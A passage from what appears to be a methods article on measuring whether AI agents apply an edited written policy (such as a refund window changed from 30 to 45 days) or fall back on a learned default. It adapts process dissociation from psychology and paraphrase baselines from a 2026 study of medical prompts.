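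### Objections to the method

Critics have mostly attacked the assumption that the two processes are independent. Curran and Hintzman (1995) argued against it in *Violations of the Independence Assumption in Process Dissociation*, and Balota reports that they found consistent correlations between the two estimates. *In defense of functional independence* replied that even very high correlations across items would have trivial effects, and that Curran and Hintzman's results probably came from using the procedure under unsuitable conditions.

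A policy tester can avoid part of this dispute, because d is only the share of answers decided by the default, and calculating it doesn't require assuming independence. Estimating the default's strength does require an assumption about how reading and defaults are related. Model A failed to follow the written rule in 40 percent of cases and used its default in 30 percent. If reading and defaults are independent, the default was available in 75 percent of all cases. If it was also present every time the model followed the rule, the figure is 90 percent, and if it arises only when reading fails, 30 percent. Yonelinas and Jacoby made a similar point about a rival model, whose designers couldn't estimate how much familiarity contributed because they had declined to assume any relation between the two memory processes. So a tester should report d as how often the default decided the answer and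 make no claim about how strong it was the rest of the time.

The method also assumes that each process works equally well in both kinds of case. Klauer, Dittrich and colleagues (2015), in *The invariance assumption in process-dissociation models*, tested this assumption in three areas of psychology and found violations. An agent might read an unusual 15-day clause more carefully than a familiar 30-day one, and the subtraction would then understate d. Logs could show whether the agent opened the clause equally often under both documents.

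The mix of cases can change the estimates too. In one Stroop experiment that Balota describes, the estimate for automatic word reading was 0.56 when most words matched their colors and 0.30 when most conflicted, while the estimate for color naming hardly changed. *Some Problems With the Process-Dissociation Approach to Memory* found that estimates of familiarity also depended on the proportions of items in the test. An agent that decides many refunds in one conversation might also adapt to the mix of cases, so each case should have its own conversation.

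Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, criticize studies of moral judgment that use process dissociation because the method treats each kind of reasoning as free of mistakes. If someone reasons about consequences but makes a slip, the method counts that reasoning as absent. Similarly, an agent that reads the 45-day clause but miscounts adds nothing to r. So r is more accurately the share of cases in which the agent read the rule and applied it correctly. The invented policy helps detect such errors, because a model that miscounts days should do so for brass vouchers as well.

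Estimates of automatic processes can also be unstable. *Estimating the Reliability and Stability of Cognitive Processes* compared people's results on repeated tests of their associations, on a scale where 1 means perfect consistency. The control estimates reached 0.44 to 0.49, and the automatic ones only 0.23. Estimates for models may be steadier, since a tester can run as many cases as needed, but it would be wise to repeat the test with new variants before ranking models by d.

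### How much wording alone changes

Editing a rule changes the prompt's wording as well as its meaning, and models sometimes change their answers when only the wording changes. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, show how misleading this can be. They swapped the patient's gender in 919 multiple-choice questions about medical diagnosis where gender should not matter. A DeepSeek-R1 model with 8 billion parameters changed its answer to 14.9 percent of them.

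The model also changed 14.1 percent of its answers when GPT-5.2 paraphrased one sentence of each question without changing the gender. The difference between this rate and the rate after the gender swap could easily be chance (p = 0.27), so what looks like gender bias may not be due to gender. A larger model, with 70 billion parameters, changed 7.4 percent of its answers after the gender swap and 6.0 percent after the paraphrase. That difference was statistically significant (p = 0.038), so gender may have had a small effect of its own on the larger model.

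The paraphrase has to change about as much of the text as the edit it is compared with. In a separate experiment on medical advice, paraphrases that altered 5 percent of the tokens changed 6 percent of the answers to one question, while those that altered 60 percent changed 14 percent. Yang and colleagues therefore measured the share of tokens each edit changed and gave GPT-5.2 up to 50 attempts to write a paraphrase that matched it to within half a percentage point.

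They then tested whether the edit changed answers more than the paraphrase did. For the share of changed answers, they drew 1,000 random samples of the cases, with replacement, and counted how often the edit failed to come out ahead. Their more sensitive tests use the probabilities that a model gives to its possible answers. A fall in the probability of "yes" from 95 to 85 percent leaves the answer unchanged, but it is still a response to the edit. If P and Q are the probabilities before and after an edit and M is their average, one such measure is

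JSD = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

where KL(P‖M) is the sum of P log(P/M) over the possible answers. It is zero when the probabilities don't change. The researchers calculated it for the edit and for the paraphrase of each case and ran a paired test on the differences.

Much of the evidence in an earlier medical study disappeared when paraphrasing was the baseline. That study used 100 patient descriptions, three yes-or-no questions about care, and four edits that changed the patient's gender or style of writing. Yang and colleagues ran 120 tests on two Llama models and found only five significant effects, all in the smaller model when the edit made the language more expressive. With a more lenient baseline, repeated answers to the unchanged prompt, 14 of 24 combinations looked significant, but 12 of those 14 did not exceed the effect of paraphrasing.

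The method can still detect real effects. When the researchers swapped a patient's gender and asked whether the patient was male, one model changed 87 percent of its answers and the other changed 96 percent. Adding a year to the patient's age had almost no effect on answers to the same question. In a test with short biographies, changing the person's gender to female made the models more likely to choose "nurse" over "professor", although few answers flipped.

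A null result here doesn't prove that an edit had no effect. The medical samples were small, and a paraphrase that slightly changes the meaning makes the baseline too high. Large edits were also hard to match with paraphrases. When an edit changed more than 20 percent of the tokens, only 43 of 196 paraphrases came within the intended range.

### When the edit should change the answer

Swapping a patient's gender should not have changed any answers. Extending a refund window from 30 to 45 days should change the answer for every customer who requests a refund after 38 days, but not for the other three. A policy tester therefore needs to check whether the edit changed enough answers, as well as whether it changed more than a paraphrase would.

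A matching paraphrase is easy to write because the edit replaces a single number. For example, "within 30 days of purchase" could become "within 30 days from purchase". The tester should reword the 30-day and 45-day versions in the same way, then compare them within each wording.

Direction matters as well. A longer window should turn refusals into payments, so any change from payment to refusal counts against the agent. Yang and colleagues handle edits with two directions by regression, and their method suits thresholds that move both ways. Let s be +1 for a longer window and −1 for a shorter one, and let Δ be the change in the log-odds of a refund compared with the reworded base document. Then

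Δ = βs + ε

where ε is random variation. β should be large for discriminating cases and close to zero for agreeing ones. Some commercial models don't reveal their probabilities, but a tester can run each case ten times and use the share of refunds instead.

If changing the number alters more answers than paraphrasing the rule does, that shows only that the number had some effect. Suppose an agent changes its answer in 20 percent of the discriminating cases when the window moves to 45 days, and in 6 percent when only the wording changes. With 200 cases, that difference is more than four standard errors, so the new number clearly had an effect, but the agent still gave the old answer 80 percent of the time.

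The invented policy better measures what the same agent can do. If the agent changes its answer in 92 percent of the equivalent voucher cases when the limit moves from 30 to 45 days, it can find a new number, count the days and act on the result. Its rate for refunds is 72 points lower, and the most likely reason is then its 30-day default.
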